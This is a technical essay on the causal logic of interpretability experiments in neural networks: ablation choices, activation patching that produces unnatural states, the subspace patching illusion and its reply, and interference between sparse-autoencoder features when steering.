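Y is the same in both cases for every intervention, so an ablation study that records only the output could not distinguish them. Reading N distinguishes them, because N switches on after do(M = 0) only if it is a backup. Ablating one component at a time would miss both M and N in either case.

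Backup components in real networks tend to compensate only partially, so removing the main component usually has some effect. One can then ablate the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Overdetermination is harder to find because nothing indicates which components to ablate together, and a large network has too many combinations to test. Mueller recommends also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive. If M and N are both 0, setting either one to 1 changes Y.

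It isn't clear how often this problem arises. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often push the output in the same direction, but if each adds something, ablating any one of them will have a measurable effect.

Chains of causes can also mislead, because the final effect may not depend on the first cause. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a researcher may show that one head affects a second and that the second affects the output, yet find that changing the first doesn't change the output. Mueller advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the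 two components it connects.

Keeping only components that affect the output would avoid such chains, but it can remove useful parts of an explanation. In an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, a feature that promotes the next number appeared in layer 3 with no inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. The analysis also found features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data, which may explain little about how the model continues lists in general.

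Mueller suggests that effects would carry through a chain if its middle variable were the whole residual stream, because all the information passes through it. That variable would have to include the stream at every token position, since heads can carry information around any single position. Even then, the condition Mueller quotes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern also requires the first variable to be able to produce every value of the middle one, which a single head can't do. If a head changes only a part of the stream that no later component uses, the output stays the same, even though the output depends on the stream and the stream depends on the head.

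## Activation states that never occur naturally

An intervention on an activation leaves its parents at their old values, so it can put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the small network, where A := x, B := 2A and Y := A + B, B is twice A for every input. Under do(B = 6) with x = 1, however, A is 1 and B is 6. Backtracking would instead change the input to 3, which would keep B at twice A but also change A to 3.

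### Positivity fails in a deterministic network

To estimate the effect of do(B = b) from records of ordinary runs, one compares runs in which the parents have the same values and B differs. The truncated factorisation formula gives

P(y | do(B = b)) = the sum over a of P(a) × P(y | A = a, B = b)

Each value of A that occurs at all must therefore sometimes occur together with b. This condition is called positivity:

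P(B = b | A = a) > 0 whenever P(A = a) > 0

In the small network, P(B = b | A = a) is 1 if b = 2a and 0 otherwise, so the term for A = 1 and B = 6 is 0 divided by 0. The formula works only for runs in which B was already 6, and in those runs the intervention changes nothing. Running more prompts cannot produce the missing combinations, because the network's code computes B as 2A. By contrast, if few older patients in a medical study receive a drug, recruiting more patients might provide the missing data.

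Records of ordinary runs fit all four of these formulas for Y equally well:

| Formula for Y | Y under do(B = 6) with x = 1 |
|---|---|
| A + B | 7 |
| 3A | 3 |
| 1.5B | 9 |
| A + B + 10 × max(0, B − 2A) | 47 |

Recorded activations can be enough to separate B's effect from A's when B has a parent that affects nothing else, because prompts with the same A could then have different values of B. Such a parent is rare in a transformer, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream remains available to every later component.

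An experimenter who has the code can run it and get 7. But if the code contained the fourth formula, the answer would be 47, and 40 of that would come from a term that is 0 for every real input, so training would never have pushed that term toward sensible values elsewhere.

Whether a state is unnatural can also depend on which variables we include in it. After do(B = 6), the stream that leaves the layer is 7, and an input of 7/3 would also make it 7 without any intervention. Later layers that read only the stream would therefore be in a state that can also occur naturally. In a real model, the stream is a long vector, so an edited stream is unlikely to match a natural one exactly.

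### How far common edits move activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining values that each occur naturally can still produce an activation that does not. Swapping coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if every combination of individually natural values is natural, because repeated swaps can produce any such combination. If the natural activations form a convex set, that set must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A disc of radius r does not meet this condition, since combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc.

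They then measured the problem for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with a reconstruction. They used the same model and 2,000 activations.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to patch so that the network gives the outputs a proposed causal model predicts. They used 1,000 activations from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

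For each edited activation, they chose a natural one that the edit should have imitated. They compared the two groups using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points of one group must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they computed the same distance between groups of natural activations. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than this baseline. In the autoencoder test they changed no features, so the reconstruction alone moved the activations.

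Grant and colleagues say that this does not invalidate the methods. The distance counts every direction equally, including those that don't affect later components.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A change v makes no difference to a function ψ on a set of activations X if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

They call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space and propose that departures within it are harmless. For example, suppose a later layer uses only the sign of one coordinate. Without patching, that coordinate is 5 when a second coordinate is 10, and 0.5 when the second is 1. Patching 0.5 into the first case gives the pair (0.5, 10), which never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same. The patch is harmless for a claim about the output, but it could still matter for a claim about some step inside ψ.

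A departure can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations of the relevant kind. Their example is a small network that assigns an activation to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and to class B otherwise. A researcher adds the mean difference between the classes to two kinds of class B activation:

| Activation | Hidden units | Sum |
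|---|---|---|
| class A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| class A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, either kind | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| class B, first kind, edited | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| class B, second kind, edited | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class, but the first does so only through the third unit, which no natural activation switches on. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the mean difference captures how the network recognises class A.

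A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit combines with a context value c to support a third class, C. The network classifies the edited activation as A when c is below 0.75 and as C when c is above 0.75. Without the edit, no value of c below 1 produces class C. An experimenter who tested only values of c below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

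One remedy they discuss is to project an edited activation onto the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. In the example this removes the effect, and they take that as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused it. However, the projection moves both edited activations to the same point, the average of the two natural kinds, and the network gives that point a score of 0. The second edited activation therefore loses its class too, even though it used only the first unit, which ordinary class A activations also use. The average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which also matters for mean ablation.

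### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the departures. They add a second objective to DAS, the Counterfactual Latent loss, from earlier work by Grant. Suppose that a patch should leave one high-level variable at u and another at w. The method collects natural activations for which the proposed causal model gives these same values, and averages them to get a target t. For an edited activation h, the loss is

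½ × (distance between h and t)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of h and t)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of patches after which the output matches the proposed causal model's prediction.

A modified loss applies only to the directions that represent the high-level variables, and it can replace the original objective entirely. It was tested on a small classifier with artificial activations, in which two known directions determine ten classes and 16 other dimensions contain noise. The distance along the two directions was 0.032 with the original objective and 0.007 with the modified loss, and accuracy was 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively.

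The modified loss had a bigger advantage on unfamiliar classes, when the directions were learned on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Over 30 training runs, a larger distance in training went with lower accuracy on these unfamiliar classes, and accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But there were ten runs for each of three combinations of the objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain some of this correlation.

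The paper warns that hidden pathways can still be active even when the distance is smaller. The method also takes its targets from the proposed causal model, so if that model sorts the activations wrongly, the edits move them towards the wrong averages.

### The subspace patching illusion

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a way in which patching a single direction can mislead. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one changes the activation's component along v to its value on another prompt and leaves all perpendicular directions alone:

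new activation = old activation + (component on the other prompt − component on this prompt) × v

Their toy network has one input and three hidden values:

- h₁ := x
- h₂ := 0
- h₃ := x
- output := 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The direction h₁ is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The direction h₂ is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. The input reaches the output through h₃.

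The diagonal between the first two directions is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The component along v is 5/√2 at x = 5 and 1/√2 at x = 1. Patching this component from x = 5 into x = 1 therefore adds (4/√2)v, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2.

| Patch from x = 5 into x = 1 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ alone | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ alone | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ alone | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
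| diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching along the diagonal between them works as well as patching h₃. The diagonal patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected direction and passes it to the output through the dormant one. This is a valid intervention, since the input stays at 1, the weights stay the same, and the component along v takes exactly the intended value.

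Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, in which the model should name Mary rather than John. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the names, one in the feedforward part of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this feedforward part. It computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values are disconnected from its output.

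They scored each patch by how much it reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely. They then removed from each direction the part that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that can't affect where the three name mover heads attend.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Share of predictions switched |
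|---|---|---|
| all of the feedforward part's hidden values | −8% | 0% |
| the direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the direction found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The stream direction keeps most of its effect in this test, but the feedforward direction loses most of its effect. Patching all the hidden values should include any information the feedforward direction carries, yet it slightly favors the correct name. The researchers even found such a direction after replacing the feedforward part's weights with random numbers. They expect one to exist in almost any unused feedforward part between two components that communicate through the stream.

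### The reply

Some of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with 70% of patches succeeding in the stream and 4% in the feedforward part. They disagree with Makelov et al. about what the results mean.

They first argue that h₃, the direction that clearly carries the signal in the toy network, would also fail the test. This direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching with h₃ raises it to 5, so removing the disconnected part eliminates four fifths of the effect.

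This calculation depends on the remainder having a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Once we rescale the remainder, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but that follows only from a formula that doesn't apply after rescaling. The diagonal also passes, because the toy network has a single output and every direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling. So the toy network isn't evidence that the test rejects good directions, and we can't use it to check whether the test rejects bad ones.

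Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. There is no reason for the directions in which inputs can make activations vary to be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that the network really uses can have a large disconnected part. They conclude that the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about a network's geometry.

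They also point out that the toy network has a second description. Write p for the component along the diagonal and q for (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Then

output = √2p − √2q + h₃

For an ordinary input the three terms are x, −x and x. One can say that the signal travels through h₃ while p and q cancel, or through p while q and h₃ cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that nothing in the toy network favours one description. They find exact cancellation implausible in real models, particularly since the directions appear even with random weights. They add that redescribing GPT-2 in this way would mean mixing activations from different kinds of component. This is a reason to prefer one description, but it assumes that components are the right units of explanation.

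In their reply, Wu and colleagues are also sceptical of the experiments. They see switching only 4% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can fall by 50% when the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true when the model is almost undecided, but in this task the odds in favour of the correct name are about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction in the logit difference lowers them to about 6 to 1. The patch has a real effect, though usually not enough to change the answer.

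Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT2-XL that changed single facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may simply make the model return one particular answer.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation also requires a choice of value. Resample ablation takes the replacement from another prompt, so it is activation patching under another name. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can measure how inconsistent each edit makes the small network by the gap between B and 2A:

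| Ablation | B for x = 1, 2, 3 | Average gap between B and 2A | Does the value of B occur naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | no |
| mean | 4, 4, 4 | 1.3 | yes, for x = 2 |
| resample | 2, 4 or 6 at random | 1.8 | always |

Resampling gives B only natural values, but it produces a larger average mismatch with A than the mean does. The mean of a set of vectors generally isn't a natural value, as the class A example showed. The ranking of these methods can also change from one network to another. For example, zero may be the most common value of a component that is usually inactive.

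Zero ablation removes everything a component adds to the stream, including any constant it adds for every prompt. If B were 10 for every input, zero ablation would lower Y by 10, while the other two methods would change nothing. A large effect under zero ablation therefore shows that later computation relies on the component's output, but not that the output contains information about the prompt.

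Mean ablation keeps a component's average contribution and removes the variation. It is the better choice for testing whether the network needs what the component computes about a particular prompt. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Averaging over sentences with the same structure retains information about that structure, most of which is lost when averaging over all kinds of text.

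Resampling gives the component information from a different prompt. This can do more damage than removing information, since a head that copies the wrong name supports a wrong answer. A carefully chosen second prompt makes the test more specific. For instance, swapping the order of Mary and John changes what the model should compute about position but keeps the names the same. When ablating several components, taking all their values from the same second prompt avoids the further mismatch that would come from using a different prompt for each.

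### Which claims need natural activations

On one view, an intervention only has to be well defined. Experimenters in other fields routinely create conditions that would not arise naturally, and Galles and Pearl's definition deliberately allows a circuit to enter states it could never reach on its own. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they treat the effects of unusual patches as discoveries about the network. On the other view, an intervention has to show how the network works in ordinary use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) accordingly lists among the assumptions behind patching that it does not activate dormant circuits, and argues that papers should state such assumptions.

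The second view can't require the whole state to be natural, because that would forbid every informative intervention on B. In a deterministic network, B is consistent with its parents only if it has the value they would have given it, and setting it to that value changes nothing. Patching in values from other prompts can also produce unnatural states. In the toy network, all natural activations have the form (x, 0, x), but patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and patching the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1). This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that such patching stays within the natural activations by construction.

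Distance from the nearest natural activation doesn't correctly separate the good patch from the misleading one either, since the good patch is 2.8 away and the misleading one only 2.4. The misleading patch differs in that it moves h₂ away from 0, and the output depends on that movement. A workable standard is that the later computation should use the same routes after the edit as in ordinary runs.

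| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Writing this value here changes the output on these prompts | a correct edit and its result; the state may be unnatural |
| This component is able to affect the output | one value that changes the output, natural or not |
| This steering vector reliably makes the model polite | results from the contexts where people will use it |
| The network ordinarily carries the order of the names in this direction | a patch that works through routes already active in ordinary runs |

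For the fourth kind of claim, a researcher can check whether the edit switches on units that stay off for natural activations, and whether patching the whole component has an effect in the same direction. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass a patch there at the same token position.

Fact editing can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Researchers can change a fact in a language model with a small edit to the weights of one feedforward layer. Makelov and colleagues show that in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, such edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention depends heavily on the disconnected part of the direction. They see nothing wrong with using a dormant route if the aim is to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it would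 be a mistake to conclude that the layer had stored the original fact. Edits that work through dormant routes would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to contain them.

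## Whether one feature can be set without changing others

An intervention sets one variable without changing the functions that determine the others, so it must be possible for the variables to vary separately. This is impossible when two variables represent the same quantity, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Features in a neural network raise a similar problem because many of them are functions of the same activation vector, so an edit meant for one may change others.

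### Independent fixability

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes a test for whether variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. Variables satisfy independent fixability if it is possible to set each one to any value it can take individually while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. A combination of values counts as possible even if the system's own causes would never produce it, unless logic, mathematics, meaning or the structure of the state space rules it out.

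For example, nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so these two fail the test and neither causes the other. A nerve cell's membrane voltage and the conductance of its ion channels pass the test, even though the channels are part of the membrane. In the experiments behind the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse, a voltage clamp held the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage.

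In the small network, where A := x, B := 2A and Y := A + B, the variables A and B pass the test because we can hold A at 1 and B at 6. We can also add a third variable, S = A + B. If the program stores S and later steps use the stored value, we can overwrite it with 5 while A is 1 and B is 2, so all three variables pass. If S is only our name for the sum, it must be 3 when A is 1 and B is 2, so the test fails. The same formula can be a causal assignment or a definition, and we can tell which from the code.

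Woodward doesn't apply the test to neural networks, but we can infer what it implies for features. Let a feature's reading be the component of an activation vector along the feature's direction. If no direction is a weighted sum of the others, there is a vector for every combination of readings, and the features pass. But an m-dimensional space can contain at most m such directions, and sparse autoencoders usually have many more than m features, so some readings depend on others. In a plane, for instance, the readings r₁ along (1, 0) and r₂ along (0.6, 0.8) determine the reading along (0, 1), which is (r₂ − 0.6r₁)/0.8, so the third reading can't change while the first two stay fixed.

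We could instead treat a feature as the coefficient by which the autoencoder multiplies its direction. An experimenter can choose these coefficients freely, but later layers receive only the resulting vector, and different coefficients can produce the same vector. A coefficient of 1 on (0.6, 0.8) gives the same vector as 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.8 on (0, 1), so the network can't respond differently to these two sets of coefficients.

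### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe what goes wrong when someone sets a variable that is defined from others. Total cholesterol in their example is the combination of two kinds, HDL and LDL. HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it. HDL also causes a second illness, Disease 1. The numbers are invented:

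| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease | Probability of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Setting the total to medium could mean either of the middle rows, so the probability of heart disease could be 0.1 or 0.8. In the population Spirtes and Scheines describe, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall rate of heart disease 48%. A drug that brings everyone's total to medium could therefore cut that rate to 10% or raise it to 80%. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would yield one of these rates, and its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could yield the other.

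The ambiguity can also hide an effect. A causal search that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous would return "no effect" of total cholesterol on Disease 1 from these data. A search that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell", which is right because raising total cholesterol through HDL does cause Disease 1.

Some coarse variables avoid this defect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease depends only on the total, so both ways of reaching medium give 0.3. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous. On Woodward's account, a coarse variable is a cause of an effect only if all, or almost all, of the ways of realising its value produce the same result. The temperature of a gas meets this condition for pressure, because almost any arrangement of molecules with that temperature gives the same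 pressure. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* likewise judges total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause in the original example.

The parallel for networks is a direct inference. Suppose a researcher measures toxicity as T = n₁ + n₂, the sum of two neurons' activations, and a later layer computes a refusal score R = 3n₁ − n₂. Both neurons start at 1, and the researcher wants to raise T from 2 to 4.

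| Edit | n₁, n₂ | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| raise n₁ only | 3, 1 | 4 | 8 |
| raise both equally | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| raise n₂ only | 1, 3 | 4 | 0 |

Setting toxicity to 4 can increase refusals or eliminate them, depending on the edit. Steering along a fixed direction always picks the same row, so the edit is precise, but the result shows the effect of that edit rather than of toxicity in general. If R were 3(n₁ + n₂), every edit that set T to 4 would give R = 12, and the researcher could correctly refer to the effect of toxicity on refusal.

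Real features can be spread over far more than two units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of autoencoder features that controls which country the language model Gemma 2 2B assigns to a city. The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the type of autoencoder.

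They also removed single features in many different contexts and measured the change in the logits. Few features changed the logits in the same direction each time. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying words from the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since the word to be copied keeps changing. So even a precisely specified edit to one feature may have no single effect across contexts.

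### Fat-handed interventions

A more general objection would rule out all coarse variables as causes. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes its target and also changes another cause that affects the outcome by a separate route. Woodward's conditions exclude such interventions. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that under these conditions a variable can't be a cause if it supervenes on smaller parts, meaning that it can't change unless the parts do.

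In the two-neuron example, T can't change unless n₁ or n₂ changes, and both neurons are causes of R. Any edit to T therefore also changes another cause of R, and holding both neurons fixed would hold T fixed too. By this argument, there is no proper intervention on T with respect to R, so T doesn't cause R. The argument applies equally when R is 3(n₁ + n₂), even though every way of setting T to a given value then produces the same R. Baumgartner also considers a weaker version of Woodward's theory and argues that it either doesn't apply to such cases or makes the causal claims meaningless.

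Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. We hold other causes fixed to rule them out as the source of the change in the outcome. But T consists of n₁ and n₂, so they aren't competing causes. The three variables fail independent fixability, and it would be contradictory for T to change while n₁ and n₂ stay the same. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the objection, and then a new way in which it could in principle be overcome.

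Woodward's reply seems right for the neurons that make up T, but it doesn't justify an edit that also changes a different feature. Suppose n₂ and a third neuron, n₃, represent politeness, U = n₂ + n₃, which also affects refusals. Raising n₁ and n₂ together is then fat-handed, because it changes both T and U, and U is a separate cause of refusals. T and U can be set independently, and raising n₁ alone is a better edit because it changes only T.

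### Interference between directions

The same thing happens with directions that aren't perpendicular. Take two features with the unit directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of these directions, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 0.6. Adding δ times the second direction to an activation therefore raises the second reading by δ and the first by 0.6δ. Starting from the activation (2, 1), with δ = 1:

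| Change | New activation | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| add (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 1.8) | 2.6 | 3 |
| add (0, 1.25) | (2, 2.25) | 2 | 3 |

The last edit raises the second reading by the same amount without changing the first. To find it, we have to know which other directions' readings must stay fixed. If those directions span the whole space, no edit can keep all their readings unchanged.

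Whether the middle edit causes interference also depends on how later layers use the activation. A layer that takes the component along (1, 0) receives 2.6 after the edit instead of 2. A layer that takes the component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second direction, receives 1 before and after the edit.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a bound on how much damage such overlaps can do. In their theory, an activation is a sum of d unit directions, each multiplied by the true amount Z of its feature. The model recovers each amount as the component along that direction, so it picks up interference from the others. The researchers then shift one feature by δ and compare the model's output probabilities with those it would give if it recovered every amount correctly. Averaged over the choice of feature,

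expected squared error ≤ ½a² × (expected squared interference before the edit) + ½a² × δ²(d − 1)μ

Here, a is the largest factor by which the map from features to output scores can stretch a vector, and μ, the dictionary's coherence, is the average squared inner product between two different directions. For the two directions above, d = 2 and μ = 0.36, so δ²(d − 1)μ = (0.6δ)², the square of the unwanted shift.

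Making the directions more nearly perpendicular lowers μ and tightens the bound, but μ can't reach 0 when there are more features than dimensions. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1, where m is the number of dimensions. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the squared shifts in the other readings add up, on average, to at least nine times the square of the intended shift, although each of these shifts may be tiny. An autoencoder that keeps only its largest readings would discard many of them, but the theory doesn't model this step.

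The bound is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that overlapping features must cause errors in the output. The theory also treats the features as exogenous, meaning that none has parents among the others, so we can't use it to determine whether editing a feature leaves its causes undisturbed.

#### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues then tested whether lower coherence helps. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between its feature directions. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each training step. They inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so that everything passing that point went through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. They did this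 without the penalty and at three penalty strengths.

Each autoencoder had 12 features that seemed to stand for male first names. The researchers put each name into 30 word problems and replaced its feature with each of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. A clean edit should change the name in the model's solution and nothing else.

The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions with no penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The penalty did not significantly change how often the model solved the problem. In one case, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one that was active on examples about aquariums led the model to write about "Aquaman", and it still got the right answer, 624.

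Their two other measures give less regular results. The first is the share of the unedited solution that survives, in order, in the edited one, and the second is the divergence between the features active in the two solutions, which should be low.

| Penalty | Share of text kept | Divergence between features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
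| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did best on both, but for the share of text kept, its confidence interval overlaps the one for no penalty. The two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty even though they made the directions closer to perpendicular, so coherence is not the only thing that determines how clean an edit is.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary language model, because Miller and colleagues trained both the dictionary and the model. The version without a penalty went through the same fine-tuning, so comparing the penalties is fair, but none of the tests shows how cleanly one could swap names in the original Gemma. Miller and colleagues also point out that the name in a word problem isn't an ancestor of the answer, so the intact arithmetic shows that the edit didn't spill over into it, but not that editing a quantity the answer depends on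 would produce the right new answer.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested features on several concepts at once. They generated sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), and controlled how strongly some of these concepts were correlated in the training data. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations these sentences produced in two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

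Most features were informative about only one concept, so the concepts looked well separated when judged by what the features predicted. But each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. The researchers therefore expected that steering one feature might affect its own concept too little, but they did not expect it to affect other concepts.

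For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature most correlated with it and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors couldn't affect the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept, and the researchers computed

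selectivity = effect on the target / sum of the effects on the values of other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Since the sum covers several concept values, the intended effect can still be larger than any one side effect. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

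Mueller and colleagues also steered two features together. The change in log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting they report. Features that don't interact can still have large side effects on each other, as with the two directions in the plane. Adding δ₁ along the first and δ₂ along the second changes the first reading by δ₁ + 0.6δ₂, so the effects add exactly even though the second edit changes the first feature. Showing that two features don't interact is therefore not enough to show that we can set one without affecting the other.

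These experiments used simple artificial sentences and only four concepts. An activation at five times its usual maximum is also far from anything the network normally produces, so some of the side effects may not occur with smaller edits.

Interpreting the side effects also depends on a causal assumption. If a model computes the domain from sentiment, steering sentiment should change the domain, and treating a low selectivity score as a failure would be a mistake. The four concepts are separate labels in the generated sentences, but Pythia and Gemma learned from other text, where such dependencies may exist. To tell interference from a genuine effect, a researcher would need to know where in the network the second concept changed.

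### Copies that the edit leaves behind

Even a perfectly selective edit may reach only part of a concept, because a network can hold the same information in several places. Judging by the structure of transformers, attention heads in earlier layers may already have copied the city to other positions before someone edits it at layer 10 of the last position, and heads after layer 10 can still read those copies.

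A small example has one concept with two copies:

- G₁ := x
- G₂ := G₁
- Y := G₁ + G₂

When x = 1, Y is 2. Under do(G₂ = 0), Y falls to 1 because G₁ still contributes. Under do(G₁ = 0), G₂ and Y also become 0. The edit do(G₂ = 0) satisfies Pearl's definition for the variable G₂ because it leaves the parent G₁ unchanged, but for the same reason it is an incomplete edit to the concept.

A concept graph with a single variable G has no value that corresponds to G₁ = 1 and G₂ = 0. "Set G to 0" is therefore ambiguous, like setting total cholesterol to medium. A small effect on Y might mean that the concept matters little, or that most of the later computation used the unedited copy. Researchers can look for copies by training probes at other positions and layers, then edit all the copies or start from the earliest. They should decide which copies belong to the concept before they see Y, to avoid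 the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe.

### Features at the same layer

When a network has several copies of a concept, editing one changes too little of the concept. An edit can also fail to update a second concept that depends on the first, if the features for both are at the same layer. Joshi and colleagues write each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's activations, so no activation is a parent of another in the same layer. We can infer that the same is true of features.

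Suppose that layer 12 represents "city" and "country" in perpendicular directions, and that a prompt about Paris gives the values Paris and France. If the concept graph has an arrow from city to country, do(city = Tokyo) should change the country to Japan. But overwriting the city at layer 12 leaves the country at that layer as France, because the model doesn't compute one from the other there. Whether the country changes at layer 12 is therefore not evidence for or against the arrow, since it could change only if the two directions overlapped.

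The network may still compute the country from the city, but the two must then be represented at different depths. If layers after 12 compute the country, they will receive Tokyo from the edit, and the country should change there. They may also receive the old value, France, which is still in the stream, and the output would then depend on how they handle the conflict. If the network had already computed the country by layer 12 from an earlier copy of the city, the edit comes too late and must be made at an earlier layer. An alignment map, which matches each concept to the activations that represent it, therefore has to specify layers as well as directions.

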